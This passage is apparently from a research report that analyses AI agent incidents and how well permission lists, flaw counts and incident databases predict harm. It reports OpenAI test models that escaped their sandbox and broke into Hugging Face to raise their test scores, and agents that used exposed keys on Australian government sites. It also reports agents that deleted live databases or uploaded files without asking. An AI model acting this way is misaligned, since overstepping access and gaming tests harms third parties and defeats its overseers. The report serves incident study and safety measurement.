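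OpenAI's review found that its models had also used three other Australian sites in questionable ways. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. In New South Wales, agents used credentials from a public crime-mapping tool to make requests that returned configuration details and logs. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the material they downloaded seems to have been public. Much of the difference in outcomes may have come from how well each site protected its data, which no measure of the agent could capture.

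The break-in at Hugging Face came a month later. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a service for downloading approved software. They then broke into Hugging Face to get information that would raise their test scores.

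This case did need unusual ability. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, links OpenAI's test, run with the model's guardrails off, to ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities. In May 2026 results, the two best models exploited 157 and 120 of them, a third exploited 54, and every other model tested exploited fewer than 15. A list of permitted actions would have been short and reassuring, because the environment allowed only limited access to one internal service. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that even this connection meant the environment wasn't truly sealed.

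### The cases compared

| Case | Was a relevant CVE public before the harm? | Would a list of actions have included the ones used? | Did the harm need unusual model ability? | Permission or human decision that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | None known | Yes | No | Write access to live data without approval for each command |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | None known | Partly; the token was easy to miss | No | A powerful token left in a repository |
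| EchoLeak, June 2025 | No known harm; the flaw has a CVE | Partly; the outgoing route was easy to miss | No | Letting strangers' email mix with private data |
| Langflow, 2025 | Yes, before CISA confirmed attacks | Yes | No | Leaving unpatched servers open to the internet |
| Espionage, 2025 | Unknown | Yes | Disputed | The attackers' choice of targets |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Unknown | Only web access | Probably; the difficulty is unclear | Live internet access without the full safeguards |
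| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Not for the flaw in the test environment; otherwise unknown | Only the link to the download service | Yes | Guardrails off and a link left open |

The Langflow case is the only one in which a published flaw in the agent's own software clearly came before the harm. A count of flaws in the agents would have given little information about the other five cases with actual victims. An agent's ability mattered most when it broke into someone else's system, and hardly at all when it damaged its owner's data.

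The last column seems to explain every case, but that may be hindsight. Many companies leave powerful tokens in repositories, and most of them don't lose a database to an agent.

### Why a list of actions seems to catch every case

A complete list of the actions an agent can take will always include the one that caused an incident. The list therefore has a sensitivity of 100 per cent, and incidents that match it are not evidence that it predicts harm. Testing whether an entry predicts harm requires knowing how many harmless agents have the same entry.

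Suppose that 100,000 agents are in use and 20 of them cause serious damage each year, or one in 5,000. These figures are invented.

| Entry on the list | Agents flagged | Harmful agents caught, of 20 | False alarms | Rate of harm among flagged agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can change something outside itself | 60,000 | 20 | 59,980 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Can delete live data without approval, checked against this year's incidents | 2,000 | 16 | 1,984 | 1 in 125 |
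| The same entry, checked against next year's incidents | 2,000 | 8 | 1,992 | 1 in 250 |

Every harmful agent has the broad entry, but so do 60 per cent of the harmless ones. An agent with the entry is only 1.7 times as likely to cause damage as an average agent. The assumption that most agents have it is realistic, since action tools made up 65 per cent of the tool downloads in Stein's study.

The narrow entry is far more informative, but the second row overstates how well it works, because the entry was tested on the same incidents that it was based on. Next year's damage may come from something else. For example, an entry about deleting data would not cover the agent described in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026), which uploaded files to the internet without asking the user so that it could get a citation from a browser.

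Even the third row would justify some precautions. Although 249 of every 250 flagged agents would cause no damage, requiring a person to approve deletions takes little effort. Banning all 2,000 agents would be much harder to defend.

Hindsight affects the other measures too. After the Hugging Face break-in, it is obvious that the models could do it. Investigators of an attack may also discover a flaw and publish a CVE for it, which would look like a correct prediction to anyone who ignored the dates. Researchers can use the dates on CVE records to exclude late ones. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 23 per cent of the flaws VulnCheck added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication. An owner who wants to test a list of actions would need to save a dated copy before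 an incident.

Some methods of classifying incidents by cause rely on judging afterward what would have prevented them. *The CASE Framework* (2026) gives each incident one primary code. The first code applies if a correctly designed single-agent loop would have prevented the incident. The others cover failures that required several agents to interact, human oversight that existed but lacked the capacity or authority to act, and operational failures such as missing monitoring. Two coders who agree on every fact could still choose different codes. The PocketOS deletion could go under the first code because a well-designed agent wouldn't use a token it happened to find, under oversight because a person had approved the work, or under operations because someone had mishandled the token.

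### What incident databases contain

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures, and one of the largest collections is the AI Incident Database. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts the database at 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026. That is about four reports per incident, so a count of news reports would mostly measure publicity.

General databases are hard to use for studying agents because many records don't name an agent in their titles. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, a repository that also includes controversies, for a total of 3,754 records. Searches for the names of 98 agent products and the words "agent" and "bot" helped find 979 candidates, 29 of which were duplicates. The researchers checked the other 950 against the original reports and excluded 255, for example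 because the product was speculative or wasn't really an agent. The remaining 695 all involved failures that arose as people and agents interacted.

The databases also disagree about what an incident is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some definitions include potential harm and others don't, so EchoLeak would count as an incident only under some. It also raises the question of when one incident ends and another begins. OpenAI's visits to four Australian sites could be counted as one incident with a single cause, or as four with different victims. Incident taxonomies classify either causes or harms, and nobody has applied any of them to the whole AI Incident Database.

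The Agent Incident Registry is more useful here because it covers only agents and other autonomous systems, and separates actual harm from demonstrations. Kumar, HN and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates, which left 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked all of them. The second could see the first's labels, so the check doesn't measure whether two people working separately would agree.

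| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| A flaw or threat that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| A demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 | 3% |

Overall, 38 per cent of the records involve actual harm. That share mostly reflects the mix of sources, so it isn't the chance that an agent incident will hurt someone. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to about 27 per cent without any agent becoming safer.

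The labels also depend on a strict reading of harm. In one of the three demonstrations that caused harm, researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't agreed to take part. One of the two reported flaws is included because someone used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package. Neither outcome is good evidence of how many other people might suffer the same thing.

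The registry can't show whether agents with longer or more dangerous lists of actions cause more harm. Its field for the tools each agent could use is "unknown" in all 487 records. Public sources also give too little information about how much authority the agents had, whether their actions were reversible and how much money anyone lost. Links to CVEs are optional, so an incident without a link may still involve a CVE.

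### Harm without an attacker

The main analysis by Kumar, HN and colleagues uses 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 involved actual harm, and 34 of the 81 (42 per cent) had no attacker. The wider catalogue includes documented cases of destructive commands, unrequested publication and physical machines that did not behave as intended.

A count of flaws is unlikely to predict incidents that involve no attacker. Nobody can work out from these figures what share of all agent harm such incidents make up, because the registry contains only what people chose to publish. A company will struggle to hide a deleted database from customers, however embarrassing it is, but may never notice a stolen file. Even so, with 34 cases, harm without an attacker is not a rare exception in the public record.

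Tests built around attacks miss the same cases. Kumar, HN and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents. Every test plants an attacker's instruction in a tool's output, so none would show whether an agent ignores a code freeze when nobody is attacking it.

Engineers' records contain many more failures that involved no attacker, most of them less dramatic. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 incidents in systems with at least two AI components. Of these, 97 came from public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. Each incident had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted the on-call engineer. Two researchers independently classified each incident by where the system had failed.

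| Where the system failed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving information | 38 | 25% |
| Generating output | 31 | 21% |
| Using tools | 29 | 19% |
| Coordinating steps or agents | 28 | 19% |
| Connecting components | 24 | 16% |

Tool-use failures include time-outs that spread from one service to the next, and coordination failures include agents that retry the same step forever. A list of available actions wouldn't predict these failures, because they come from ordinary actions taken at the wrong time or too many times. The sample leaves out incidents with no documented cause, which may include the strangest ones.

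### Whether more autonomous agents do more harm

Among the 336 registry records, the share with actual harm is 8 per cent for both assistants and agents that need approval, 24 per cent for semi-autonomous agents and 54 per cent for fully autonomous ones. These figures seem at first to support most expert scoring schemes, which treat autonomy as a major source of danger.

Much of this pattern comes from how the cases became public. Failures without an attacker and real attacks make up 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents but only 7 of the 83 on assistants. Most of the rest are demonstrations and reported flaws, which almost never involve actual harm. Researchers have published many demonstrated attacks on assistants such as Copilot, so the assistant group includes many cases in which no harm occurred.

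Kumar, HN and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if each group had the same mix of sources. The adjusted shares did not rise steadily with autonomy: they were 42 per cent for assistants, 41 per cent for agents that need approval, 34 per cent for semi-autonomous agents and 45 per cent for fully autonomous ones. These figures aren't reliable either, because the group that needs approval has only one or two records of each kind that usually involves harm. The registry therefore can't show whether autonomy makes agents more dangerous, though cases such as Replit make it seem likely.

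### Who reports incidents

The public record depends heavily on a few sources. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records. Excluding that site raises the share of records with actual harm from 24 to 31 per cent, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent. The researchers' employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they disclose.

Developers decide what to reveal about most incidents inside their own laboratories. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in mid-August, about two months after it happened, and only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted a review of earlier tests. It told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better. The Agent Incident Registry couldn't have included the case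 because it closed its data set on 5 September, before the government made the breach public.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the four as critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In September OpenAI had introduced a framework for tracking and publishing such cases. An analyst quoted by Chan called it a step in the right direction, although still "internal and voluntary". If OpenAI publishes more incidents than its competitors, it may look more dangerous only because it discloses more.

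According to Booth, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The Hugging Face break-in didn't reach that level. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature originally passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in.

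### The missing denominator

Even if every incident were reported, calculating an incident rate would also require the number of agents in use. Suppose that agents with payment tools cause 30 incidents in a year and agents without them cause 10. If each group has 10,000 agents, those with payment tools have three times the incident rate. But if 90,000 agents have payment tools and 10,000 don't, those with payment tools cause one incident per 3,000 agents, compared with one per 1,000 for the others. Incident databases contain the incident counts but not the number of agents in each group.

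A fair comparison of incident rates might divide by tasks, hours of work or uses of a particular tool rather than by the number of agents, because an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day has far more chances to fail than one that handles ten. Download figures don't provide these counts, but developers and the companies that run agents have much better data in their logs.

Aviation has had this problem for decades. NASA runs a voluntary system for reporting safety problems, and it states that the reports can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur or whether they are becoming more common. Investigators can still learn from the reports how accidents happen, and agent incidents are useful in the same way. For example, a designer can learn from EchoLeak to check automatic loading of outside content, even if no one knows how many assistants allow it.

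Researchers could get further without counting every agent by using a case-control study, the design that Allodi and Massacci borrowed from medicine to study exploited flaws. For each agent involved in an incident, they would find five others of the same type, in use at the same time and for similar work, that had caused none. They would then compare permissions, open flaws and model test scores as they stood before the incident. As an invented example, suppose that 40 of 50 agents involved in incidents could delete live data without approval, compared with 50 of 250 others. The odds ratio would be

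(40 ÷ 10) ÷ (50 ÷ 200) = 16

which would be strong evidence that the permission helps to identify dangerous agents. If 200 of the 250 comparison agents also had the permission, the ratio would be 1 and the permission would be useless as a warning, even though it was present in 80 per cent of the incidents.
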